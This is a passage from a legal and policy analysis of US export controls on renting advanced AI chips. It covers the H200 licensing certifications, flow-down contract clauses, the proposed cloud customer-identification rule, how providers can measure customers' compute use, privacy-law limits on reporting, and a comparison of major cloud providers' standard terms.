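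The House and Senate versions may also differ in which services they cover. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A narrow definition could cover some forms of rented computing power but not others, which would give GPU rental firms' customers a reason to move to the forms it doesn't cover.

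Representative Michael Lawler introduced the House version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026. The Senate then referred it to its banking committee, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial tracking site. Backers of the Senate version, S. 3519, include Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq. Support from both parties was not enough for an earlier version, which passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also reports that industry groups and foreign governments have resisted the new version because of the broad authority it would give the United States over an international service.

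FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass the bill in late June 2026. If the Senate does not act before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. American providers will then continue to rely on the 2009 opinion for chips that have never left the country.

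## The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China

Ten months before the November rule, BIS had already made a chip licence depend on who would rent the chips, even while loosening its controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, covers Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China. BIS previously presumed that it would deny licences for these chips, but it now reviews applications case by case if the exporter certifies a series of facts, some of which only a cloud provider or its customers can know.

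### Which sales qualify

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is 36,000.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for reexports, in-country transfers and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so a Beijing group's Singapore subsidiary does not qualify. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* points out that chips made abroad must therefore enter the United States, where they are subject to a new 25% duty, before they can go to China.

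Lawyers disagreed at first about who could buy H200s. Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reads the rule as aimed at IaaS providers in China but closed to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The regulation applies case-by-case review to end users "located in" China and presumes denial for "all other applications", which suggests that Chinese companies in China qualify. BIS evidently reads it that way too, because it has since licensed sales to Alibaba and Tencent.

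The exporter makes nine certifications, four of which concern supply and testing. For example, the total computing power of the chips exported to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the same model shipped to US customers. The other five concern who will use the chips.

### The certifications that affect rental

**Barred users.** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, and that no Entity List company, military end user or party under certain Treasury sanctions "will be granted remote access". Listed companies therefore cannot rent these chips, although the 2009 opinion left rental open to them. The provider has to ask what its customers do as well as check their names against lists, because the EAR's definition of a military end user includes national police forces and any company whose work is intended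 to support military uses.

**KYC procedures.** The exporter must obtain and submit to BIS a description of the KYC procedures that the ultimate consignee (the company abroad that receives the chips) uses to keep barred users out. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) takes this to mean that the procedures must be "sufficiently robust", but the rule sets no minimum, such as the shareholding at which a provider must identify an owner. A provider can describe a concrete procedure if its contract lets it refuse an account until the customer has documented its ownership. The provider must then keep following that procedure, because dropping a check would make the exporter's statement to BIS out of date.

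**Remote end users.** The exporter gives BIS a list of any "intended" IaaS remote end users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. These are far fewer countries than Country Group D:5, which also includes Myanmar, for example. A provider in China would have to list nearly all its domestic customers that use these chips. This is manageable for a reserved cluster with three known tenants, but a public cloud that rents single GPUs by the hour cannot know in advance who will open an account.

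If the consignee or end user provides IaaS, the exporter must also verify the provider's promise not to pass on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to end users not already named in the licence unless BIS authorises it. The exporter must likewise verify the provider's promise not to give barred users direct or indirect remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

These promises are difficult for a provider because the weights normally belong to its tenant, and on bare-metal servers the provider may never see them, so it can promise only what its tenants have promised. A tenant that posts its model online for public download has arguably transferred the weights to undisclosed recipients. Several Chinese companies release models this way, and the rule does not mention the practice, so a cautious provider would have to forbid it for models trained on these chips.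 The promise about algorithms extends to the tenant's own products. A police force that uses a chatbot the tenant trained on the cluster arguably has remote access to an algorithm, so the tenant needs to screen its customers too. The rule's text gives no end date for either promise.

The exporter must describe the physical security at the ultimate consignee. If a provider rents space in someone else's building, it needs the building's operator to supply these details and keep the measures in place. The provider's customer contract should also not promise to move a customer to another site on request, because the description covers only the original site.

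### How the list reaches BIS

Suppose a server maker in California sells 2,000 H200s to a leasing company in Shanghai. The leasing company leases them to a GPU provider in Shenzhen, which rents 400 of them to a drug-design company in Hangzhou. The server maker has to give BIS the drug company's name, but it has no contract with the drug company or even with the provider.

Flow-down clauses connect the four companies. Each contract obliges the next company to disclose its users and to put the same obligation into its own contracts:

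| Party | What it must be able to promise | What gives it grounds to promise it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company (remote end user) | Its location, headquarters and ultimate parent are as stated, and nobody else will use the chips | Its own records, and a ban on sharing access without consent |
| GPU provider | Its list includes every tenant it intends to serve on these chips | Rental contracts that make tenants identify themselves and let the provider refuse or suspend those that do not |
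| Leasing company (chip buyer) | The provider's list is complete, and no other provider will use the servers | A lease that makes the provider supply the list, impose the same terms on tenants and open its account records |
| Server maker (exporter) | The list it files names every intended remote end user in the eight destinations | A sales contract that makes the buyer obtain the list and put these duties into the lease |

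The lease clause might read, "The provider shall give no person access to the servers until that person has accepted, in writing, obligations at least as strict as those in this clause." Those obligations include the duty to pass them on. If the lease required the provider to disclose only its own tenants, a tenant that was a reseller could give fifty more companies access to the chips without disclosing any of them.

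The January rule puts the burden of checking on the seller, as BIS's May 2025 guidance did. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* noted that the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, put some of that burden on the providers themselves.

If the drug company lies about its parent, the server maker can normally claim only against the leasing company, which claims against the provider, which claims against the drug company. This chain of claims fails if one company is insolvent or one contract lacks the necessary clause. The contracts can shorten the chain by giving the exporter a direct right to enforce the disclosure duty, which both English and Chinese law allow.

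### A new tenant after the exporter has filed the list

In May the drug company gives up its 400 GPUs, and the provider wants to rent them to a robotics company in Chengdu. The January rule contains no procedure for updating the list. However, § 764.2(g) of the EAR treats statements made to BIS as continuing in effect and requires whoever made them to notify BIS immediately of any material change. The exporter has that duty, but only the provider knows about the new tenant.

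The rental contract therefore has to delay access until the information has reached the exporter. For example, the provider could be required to give the leasing company a new tenant's name fifteen business days before opening the account, and the leasing company could be required to forward it to the server maker within two days. The server maker would then have time to check the robotics company and write to BIS.

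The licence determines whether the exporter must also wait for BIS to approve the tenant. If a condition limits access to the users on the list, BIS must change the licence first. Without such a condition, notice is probably enough, because under the 2009 opinion a tenant receives computing power, not the chips. Replacing the provider is much harder. If the leasing company takes the servers back and leases them to a provider in Beijing, the chips have a new end user within China. That is a transfer (in-country), which BIS still reviews under a presumption of denial.

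A tenant can also become a barred user mid-contract, for instance if BIS adds it to the Entity List. The provider then needs to suspend access the same day. If the contract allows termination only after thirty days' notice, the exporter's certification would be untrue for a month.

### False certifications

The exporter is the first to be held responsible for a false certification because it applies for the licence. But the EAR also forbid making false statements to BIS through another person, so a provider that knowingly passes a false list up the supply chain may commit a violation. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violations can bring prison sentences of up to 20 years. BIS would struggle to collect a fine from a Shenzhen company without US assets, so an Entity List designation is the more realistic threat.

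Even an honest exporter can face civil penalties, because BIS generally does not have to prove intent, though it takes a company's precautions into account. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) considers written certifications from the buyer prudent but warns that recent enforcement cases show they cannot outweigh red flags suggesting they are false. If the drug company certifies that it has no military customers while its website advertises work for a military hospital, the flow-down clause will not protect anyone who has seen the website.

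An exporter can check the listed names against company registers and sanctions lists, but to find names the provider left out, it would have to compare the list with the provider's account and billing records. That requires an audit clause in each contract along the chain. Even with these clauses, Chinese law may limit access to the records. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and a provider could argue that this covers data an exporter will pass to BIS.

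Morgan Lewis advises exporters to ask Chinese buyers about their own customers and to consider periodic certifications that no barred user has had access to the chips or to models trained on them. It also suggests technical safeguards, such as verifying users and blocking logins by location. Inside China, a retailer and a military research institute may connect from the same city, so screening there depends mostly on identity checks. Baker McKenzie recommends controls against leaks of model weights.

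All this takes far more time than BIS estimated. BIS expected 100 additional applications a year and 28.3 additional hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application.

BIS says it "will routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals, which gives some reason to doubt how closely BIS has checked. The report does not show that any certification was false, but a licence does not prove that BIS has vetted a provider's tenants.

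### Licences and deliveries

Companies sought licences to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries in some sales. A Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), reports that BIS gave the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

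All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question" whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the applications. The Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's rules on military end users, so the approvals do not by themselves contradict the certifications. But an exporter that had to certify that Tencent would keep military users off its chips relied heavily on Tencent's own screening.

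Far fewer chips reached users. Kessler told Congress in July that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and says most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The US policy covers only end users in China or Macau, so there are few places those chips could go besides Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China.

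Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number BIS approved. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that the company said on 17 November it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. The same story reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The certification chain has therefore been tested little in practice, although a provider can serve many tenants with 10,000 chips.

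The committee's disclosure also matters for confidentiality clauses. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, explains that the Export Control Reform Act obliges Commerce to give licence information to the leaders of the responsible congressional committees on request. Mast used the Act to publish some of this information. If a tenant lets the provider put its name on the list, Congress may see the name and could make it public, so consent that covers disclosure only to BIS is too narrow.

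### What the November rule left in force

The January policy on reviewing H200 licenses appears to remain in force. BIS's summary of the November rule does not list it among that rule's changes. As the November rule took effect, Commerce told Reuters that its approach to H200 licensing "is based on" the January rule.

The two rules can apply to the same shipment. The server maker in the example knows that 2,000 H200s, with a TPP of almost 32 million, will serve Chinese companies. It therefore appears to need a licence under both the new control on data centres and the older control on exports to China. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case. The November exception for recommender systems removes only the data-centre requirement, so a Chinese video platform that wants H200s in Shenzhen to rank its videos still depends on the January certifications.

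## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers and reporting their use

The two 2026 rules require exporters and providers to find out who rents advanced chips, but neither requires providers to report regularly on how customers use them. The Commerce Department proposed such reporting in January 2024 but appears never to have finalised the rule. The proposal, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), remains the fullest official design for identifying cloud customers and reporting their use, so contract drafters can borrow from it.

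BIS based the draft on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks, then moving on before investigators could trace them. That order directed Commerce to require providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The proposal was therefore a cybersecurity measure, separate from the EAR. It would have applied to chips in the United States, which the November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover.

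### Checking who the customer is

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed rule's text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule would have required every US cloud provider to have a written Customer Identification Program, whatever its size and even if it offered only free trials. *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (McClafferty and Mince, 2024) notes that the duty applied to "US persons", which left out their foreign subsidiaries. A US cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary would have been exempt, even though it might be the one renting chips to Chinese customers in Johor.

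Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect its name, address, place of incorporation, email address, telephone number and means of payment, as well as the locations and IP addresses from which it would use the service. The provider would then have had to check these details against documents or by other methods, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years, so a provider that adopts these procedures should keep its records for five years too.

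For failed checks, the programme also had to state when the provider refuses an account, what limited use it allows while it keeps checking, and when it closes the account. The customer contract has to permit each of these steps.

#### The 25 per cent test

The provider would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning any individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. The definition closely follows one that the US Treasury's financial-crime agency uses for companies. Four founders who each own a quarter of a start-up would all count, while five investors who each own a fifth would not count by shareholding, though any who exercised substantial control still would.

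This test suits export controls poorly because it identifies individuals, while the chip rules depend on where a company is headquartered. A publicly listed group in Beijing may have no shareholder with 25%. A cloud provider serving its Singapore subsidiary might then record a chief executive as the person in control and never ask where the ultimate parent is based. The 25% threshold also falls short of the November rule's due diligence on ownership, for which BIS's summary sets no minimum shareholding. A contract can keep the 25% test for naming individuals, but it should separately require the customer to disclose its ultimate parent, the parent's headquarters and any smaller shareholder from a D:5 country or Macau.

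Customers would have had to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would have periodically rechecked their information. The proposal set no deadline for the customer's notice, so a contract has to set one.

### Dropping a foreign reseller

A provider would have had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own written identification programme, and to give Commerce a copy within ten calendar days of a request. McClafferty and Mince point out that a reseller could adopt the provider's programme by agreement. This would help small resellers, and also the provider, which could check many resellers against one set of procedures.

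Under the text in AGORA, a provider must take steps to close a reseller's account if it receives evidence that the reseller is not running its programme or is not making good-faith efforts to prevent malicious use. Once the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 calendar days. If the failure concerns reports on AI training, the provider must first notify the reseller and ask for written proof of compliance. If the reseller still does not comply, the provider must suspend service until the reseller gives adequate assurances.

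Many commercial contracts would have conflicted with these deadlines. Suppose a contract gives a reseller 60 days to remedy a breach and then 30 days' notice before termination. If the reseller refuses to check its customers, the contract would require the provider to keep serving it for another 90 days, but the rule would require the provider to drop it within 30. A termination clause modelled on the proposal therefore needs its own, shorter timetable. The proposal also did not protect the reseller's honest customers, who would lose their service too. A contract could let customers who pass the provider's checks move their workloads to direct accounts during the 30 days.

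The pressure on resellers has a practical basis, because Microsoft has already paid a US penalty over sales made through them. But the proposal gave only Commerce, not the provider, the power to request audits. The provider would therefore have depended on the reseller for most of its evidence, and would have needed an audit clause to inspect the reseller's files.

Commerce could also have imposed "special measures" barring or restricting accounts for particular foreign persons or for people in a particular country. A provider would have had at least 180 days to carry out such a measure, which would normally have lapsed after a year unless Commerce extended it. Even with 180 days' notice, a provider with a three-year contract would have needed a clause allowing it to stop service.

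### Reporting the training of large models

The provider would normally have handed over identification records only when investigators asked for them. But it would have had to report to Commerce whenever it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" had the same meaning as under the EAR.

The duty covered more than ordinary rental. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for the American company's computing service. The investor must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. A training job could also become reportable partway through, if changes to the training procedure made the model more capable than the parties had planned.

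The provider would have had 15 calendar days to report. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to the provider, which would then have had to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The reseller's 15 days could start when it learned of the training, but the provider's 30 days ran from the transaction. If the reseller discovered the training run 40 days after the transaction, the provider could apparently miss its deadline before receiving the report.

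Commerce left later interpretive rules to define how large a model must be to be reportable. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ total operations in a training run, together with a minimum cluster size. A cluster of 758 H100s, the largest within the November rule's limit, performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 40% of its rated speed, so it would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A contract that copied the order's threshold would therefore produce almost no reports about the customers that matter under § 744.24.

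### Objections and the end of the proposal

Objectors complained mainly about the proposal's breadth. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal's definition of IaaS would include content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, basic internet services that have little to do with renting GPUs. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, argued that a provider could verify foreign customers accurately only by collecting information from every customer, including Americans. The proposal's wording supports this argument, because a provider could leave an American customer out of the identification programme only after using reasonable diligence to establish that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American.

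The i2Coalition also objected that the proposed rule had no safe harbours, meaning steps that would guarantee a provider was compliant. Commerce had offered something similar, an exemption from the identification duties for providers with an approved programme for deterring abuse. But Commerce would have decided each request individually and could have revoked an exemption at any time, and the exemption did not cover the reports on AI training.

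The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale", and wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. That criticism is stronger for hacking than for export controls. A hacker may need only one cheap server for a weekend and can pay with a stolen card. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $17.5 million and usually takes weeks of negotiation, so the customer needs a company that can sign the contract and pay. That company can still be a shell, so checking who owns it matters more for export controls than checking passports.

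The technology-policy think tank ITIF accepted the government's goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but warned that creating and sharing customer records would create new privacy risks for customers and make American providers less competitive. Commenters on an earlier notice in 2021 had likewise predicted that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. BIS replied to those earlier comments that it had adapted the duties to each provider's size and risks, and that the information was either unprotected by privacy law or covered by an exemption. It did not specify the exemptions in that reply. A full answer to the 2024 comments would normally have come with a final rule.

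A narrower design would have addressed several of these objections. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended detailed checks only for customers whose total computing use passed a high threshold. They expected this to affect a handful of customers at a few large providers, which could afford the work. Microsoft had itself called for know-your-customer checks on AI computing. Commerce's proposal instead applied identity checks to all foreign customers and used a threshold only for the training reports, so it carried the cost of checking millions of small accounts.

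The i2Coalition also joined other trade associations in asking Commerce to reconsider. The change of president probably did more to stop the proposal. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and with it the instruction to require training reports and reseller checks. His own 2021 order does not appear to have been revoked, so Commerce could still revive the identity checks.

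Commerce has shown little sign of finalising the proposed rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists a different rule on cloud supply chains but not this one. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of Commerce's 2026 agenda lists it as neither pending nor withdrawn. It is also absent from the three BIS priorities in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 financial year. Each of these sources covers only a selection of rules, so they do not prove that Commerce has formally abandoned the proposal. But as of early December 2026, providers had no duty to follow it, and a provider that wants usage reports from its customers has to obtain them by contract.

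### What a provider can see

Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how many operations a customer could have performed, without seeing the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim's proposal relies on this. A customer's order also specifies the type of chip and how the provider should connect the machines. A customer that wants 1,000 GPUs with very fast links between them is more likely to be training a large model than one that wants 1,000 GPUs working separately.

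Heim and co-authors developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives providers four roles in regulation: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them. For verification, they distinguish compute accounting, which measures how much computing a job has used, from workload classification, which identifies the kind of job. They argue that a provider can do much of both with information it already holds.

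Accounting for how much computing a customer used is the easier task, although the customer's invoice gives only an upper limit, because chips on a reserved cluster may be idle while engineers fix a fault, and even busy chips rarely reach their rated speed.

Classifying a workload as training or inference relies on patterns in its network traffic and power use. During training, many chips work on separate batches of data and then combine their results to keep every copy of the model the same. This sends bursts of traffic between the servers at regular intervals and keeps power use high day and night. When a finished model answers users' questions, the load tends to rise and fall with the users' working day, and more of the traffic goes out to the internet. A provider that runs the network switches can measure this traffic even on bare-metal servers, without reading its contents.

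The patterns that distinguish training from serving users are becoming less reliable. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those answers looks much like serving users. A very large finished model must also run across several machines, creating heavy traffic between them, as training does. A customer trying to hide a training run can add useless work to disturb the pattern. Classifying a workload can therefore give a provider a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence for ending a contract.

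More recent proposals add stronger duties but don't solve this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log all access and usage patterns under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. Regulators would inspect the logs. This would make it harder to delete or invent records, but inspectors would still have to interpret ambiguous usage patterns.

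Other data have similar limits. IP addresses show where a connection appears to come from, but a customer can route it through another country. Payment records identify the account that paid, which may belong to an intermediary. Some providers offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while the chips process it, so the provider cannot read it. The provider still knows how many chips the customer has and for how long.

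The provider has to ask about everything else: who ultimately owns the customer, what the model is for, whether anyone else uses the chips, and whether the customer is combining them with capacity from another provider. Egan and Heim compare splitting a project across providers to "structuring" in banking, where people break up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. They suggest that providers share information to detect it, but competition law may restrict this.

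### A sample usage report

The proposal lists what a report on AI training must contain. The example below fills in those fields for an invented customer of an American provider that has its own chips in Johor. It adds the ultimate parent, the site, the largest number of chips available at once, the TPP and any other users, because they matter under the November rule.

| Field | Entry | Where the provider gets it |
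|---|---|---|
| Customer | Example Models Pte. Ltd., Singapore | Customer, checked against the company register |
| Ultimate parent and headquarters | Example Group Co., Ltd., Seoul | Customer's ownership chart and company registers |
| Beneficial owners | Parent's founder, 41% | Customer |
| Contact details | Business address, email and telephone number of the customer's head of infrastructure | Customer |
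| Payment | Transfers from the customer's own account at a Singapore bank | Billing records |
| Access | 14 IP addresses in Singapore and Seoul, with the date and time of each login | Login records |
| Site | Johor, Malaysia; no shared workloads with other sites | Provider's network plan |
| Most chips available at once | 1,024 H100s | Provider's allocation records |
| Aggregate TPP | 16.2 million | 1,024 × 15,830 |
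| Start and end of training | 1 March to 29 April 2027 | Customer, compared with power use |
| Chip-hours | 1,474,560 | Billing records |
| Estimated operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Calculation below |
| Purpose | Training a language model for customer service | Customer; network traffic is consistent with training |
| Other users, or capacity elsewhere | None | Customer's declaration |
| Protection of model weights | Encrypted storage; 12 employees have access; no thefts or leaks in four years | Customer |

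The number of operations comes from the number of chips, the time and the speed:

1,024 chips × 5,184,000 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second × 40% ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴

The 40% is an assumption about how much of the chips' rated speed the customer achieves. The provider should state this assumption in the report, since the true figure could be 20% or somewhat above 40%.

The run is about one-fiftieth of the provisional threshold in Biden's order. It exceeds the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP, but § 744.24 would require a licence only if the parent were in Shenzhen rather than Seoul. Whether a licence is required therefore depends on an entry that the provider can complete only with the customer's help. The billing data would not reveal a false ownership chart, although payments from an unrelated company in Shenzhen, or logins from there that did not match the stated office, would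 give the provider grounds to investigate.

### Why US law makes consent important

An American provider that sent this report to BIS without the customer's consent could violate the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving records about a customer to a US federal, state or local authority unless an exception applies, such as the customer's lawful consent.

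Investigators can also use a subpoena, which the Act does not require a judge to approve, to obtain a customer's name, address, session times, type of service, network address and means of payment. For other records, such as measurements of traffic between servers, they generally need a court order or a warrant. These are all demands about particular customers, and the Act has no exception for routine reports that an agency requires by regulation. Even a final version of the 2024 proposal might therefore have required providers to make reports that the Act prohibits. Commerce could have argued that the emergency-powers statute behind the proposal allows the president to demand reports. A provider whose customers had consented could have reported without waiting for a court to decide which law prevailed.

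The Act applies only to services offered "to the public". A company that builds one cluster for one customer under a negotiated contract can argue that it offers no such service. In 1998 a federal court in Illinois held that a firm did not serve the public merely by giving its contractor access to its email system. This argument would be harder for a GPU company that advertises to everyone. Obtaining consent also costs little compared with litigating the point.

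This Act's restriction on customer records also does not stop a provider from giving them to a private company. In the H200 chain, a provider can give its tenant list to the chip's exporter, which can file it with BIS. Contractual confidentiality and foreign law may still prevent the provider from sharing the list.

#### Whether standard terms are enough

Customers can validly consent through standard terms, but vague wording is risky. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim against Google over email scanning, because its general terms and privacy policies did not clearly tell users that it would read their messages to build advertising profiles. In 2014 the same judge held that Yahoo's users had consented to email scanning because Yahoo's terms expressly described it. These cases concerned wiretapping law and private individuals, so they are only a guide, but a court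 would probably look for similar clarity before accepting that a cloud customer had agreed to have its use reported to the government.

A term that the provider "may cooperate with authorities" is therefore a weak basis for sending BIS a monthly table. A stronger term names the recipient, lists the fields to be reported, states how often the provider will report and covers later publication by Congress. It should exclude the contents of customer files, including training data and model weights, because the Act protects contents more strictly than records and few customers would agree to disclose them.

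Standard terms are probably enough under the Act if a business customer's authorised representative accepts such a term, but three situations need more care. If an employee opened the account by clicking through the terms, the company may dispute that the employee could consent on its behalf. If the provider later adds new fields to the report, the customer's silence is poor evidence that it consented to them. If the customer is a reseller, it has to obtain its own customers' consent through a flow-down clause and promise the provider that it has done so.

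A customer may also withdraw its consent. The provider then needs a right to suspend the service, because the contract could otherwise require it to keep supplying chips whose use it can no longer report.

### Where European law limits consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, not companies. In the sample report it could cover the founder's shareholding, the infrastructure head's contact details and any IP address that someone can link to an individual. It would not normally cover the number of chips, their TPP or the parent's headquarters. The regulation can apply to an American provider that serves people in the EU, and it applies to one that operates through a European branch.

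Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or administrative decision that orders a company to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may still rely on the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a foreign authority's request is not itself such a ground. It is less certain whether a general reporting rule counts as a "decision" under Article 48. A provider that reports voluntarily avoids that question, but it still needs one legal ground for using the data and another for sending them to the United States.

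Consent in standard terms will rarely give the provider a legal basis for processing personal data or a ground for transferring it abroad. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and freely given, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A company cannot consent for its founder or engineers by signing a cloud contract, and an engineer whose job depends on using the cluster has little freedom to refuse. The provider may be able to rely on its legitimate interest in complying with US law, but it has to weigh that interest against the individuals' rights and find a separate ground for the transfer. It can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving individuals out of its reports, since the parent company, its headquarters and the number of chips are most of the facts needed to apply § 744.24.

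The EU Data Act protects the remaining, non-personal data. Since September 2025, its Article 32 has required cloud providers to take technical, legal and organisational measures, including contracts, to prevent foreign government access to data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. If no treaty applies, a provider facing such a conflict may obey a foreign order only if certain conditions are met, such as that the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and lets a court review the provider's objection. A standing duty to report every large customer would be hard to reconcile with those conditions.

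Consent is more useful here than under the GDPR, because the most likely conflict is with the customer's trade secrets or a promise of confidentiality, and the customer can waive its own protection. It cannot waive a national security law or the rights of a software supplier whose secrets appear in the same records. The article applies only to data held in the EU, so it would not cover billing records that the provider keeps only in Virginia. A provider could also argue that a cluster reserved for one customer falls outside the Data Act, which defines the services it regulates by their access to a shared and elastic pool of computing resources.

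If European law blocks the provider's report, the contract can require the customer to send the company-level information directly to BIS. The Stored Communications Act restricts providers and does not stop customers from disclosing their own records. Article 32 also applies to the provider. The customer would send the provider confirmation of filing, and the provider could suspend the service if it received none by the deadline.

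## The standard terms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle

The four large American cloud companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, publish standard terms that customers can accept online. These terms give the provider strong powers to cut a customer off, but much weaker powers to find out who owns the customer or who else is using the machines the customer rents. A provider could usually stop a rental that breaks § 744.24 if it learned of it in time. Customers that reserve large numbers of chips often negotiate contracts that replace or add to the standard terms.

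AWS's main terms are in its Customer Agreement, which it updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026). The Service Terms, updated on 11 May, override the agreement where it conflicts with them (AWS, 2026). AWS has not revised its Acceptable Use Policy since July 2021 (AWS, 2021). It made two further changes to the Customer Agreement in August. *AWS Customer Agreement* (2026), by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes them as a new rule for determining a customer's country and a new table layout. The August text quoted in ConductAtlas' *AWS may suspend for material breach* (2026) keeps June's wording on suspension for breach.

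The latest version of Google Cloud's terms that ConductAtlas recorded is dated 12 October 2026. The comparison uses the Microsoft Customer Agreement, Microsoft's Product Terms and the Oracle Cloud Services Agreement as they stood in 2025. Microsoft and Oracle may have revised them since.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 14 August 2026 | 12 October 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |
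| Export-control promise | Both parties obey applicable export and sanctions law | Customer will not breach export law or cause a breach | Customer obeys export law, including limits on end users, end uses and destinations | Both parties obey export law; no use for weapons proliferation |
| Promise about owners and sanctions | Customer, its owners and its banks are on no restricted-party list | None | None | None |
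| Main grounds for suspension | AWS reasonably determines that use could create liability, or that the customer is in material breach | Uncorrected breach of acceptable-use policy; breach of use restrictions; reasonable belief that the law requires suspension | Material breach; breach of acceptable-use policy | Belief that the customer is acting illegally, breaching acceptable-use policy or threatening the service |
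| Notice of suspension | Takes effect on notice | 24 hours to correct an acceptable-use breach; otherwise none | When reasonable | When practicable and lawful |
| Termination to comply with law | Immediate; also at a government's request | Immediate, on reasonable belief | Yes, where regulation in a country conflicts with the product or causes hardship | No separate right; either party may cancel after 30 days of government restrictions |
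| Termination by provider without cause | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice, but existing subscriptions continue | None |
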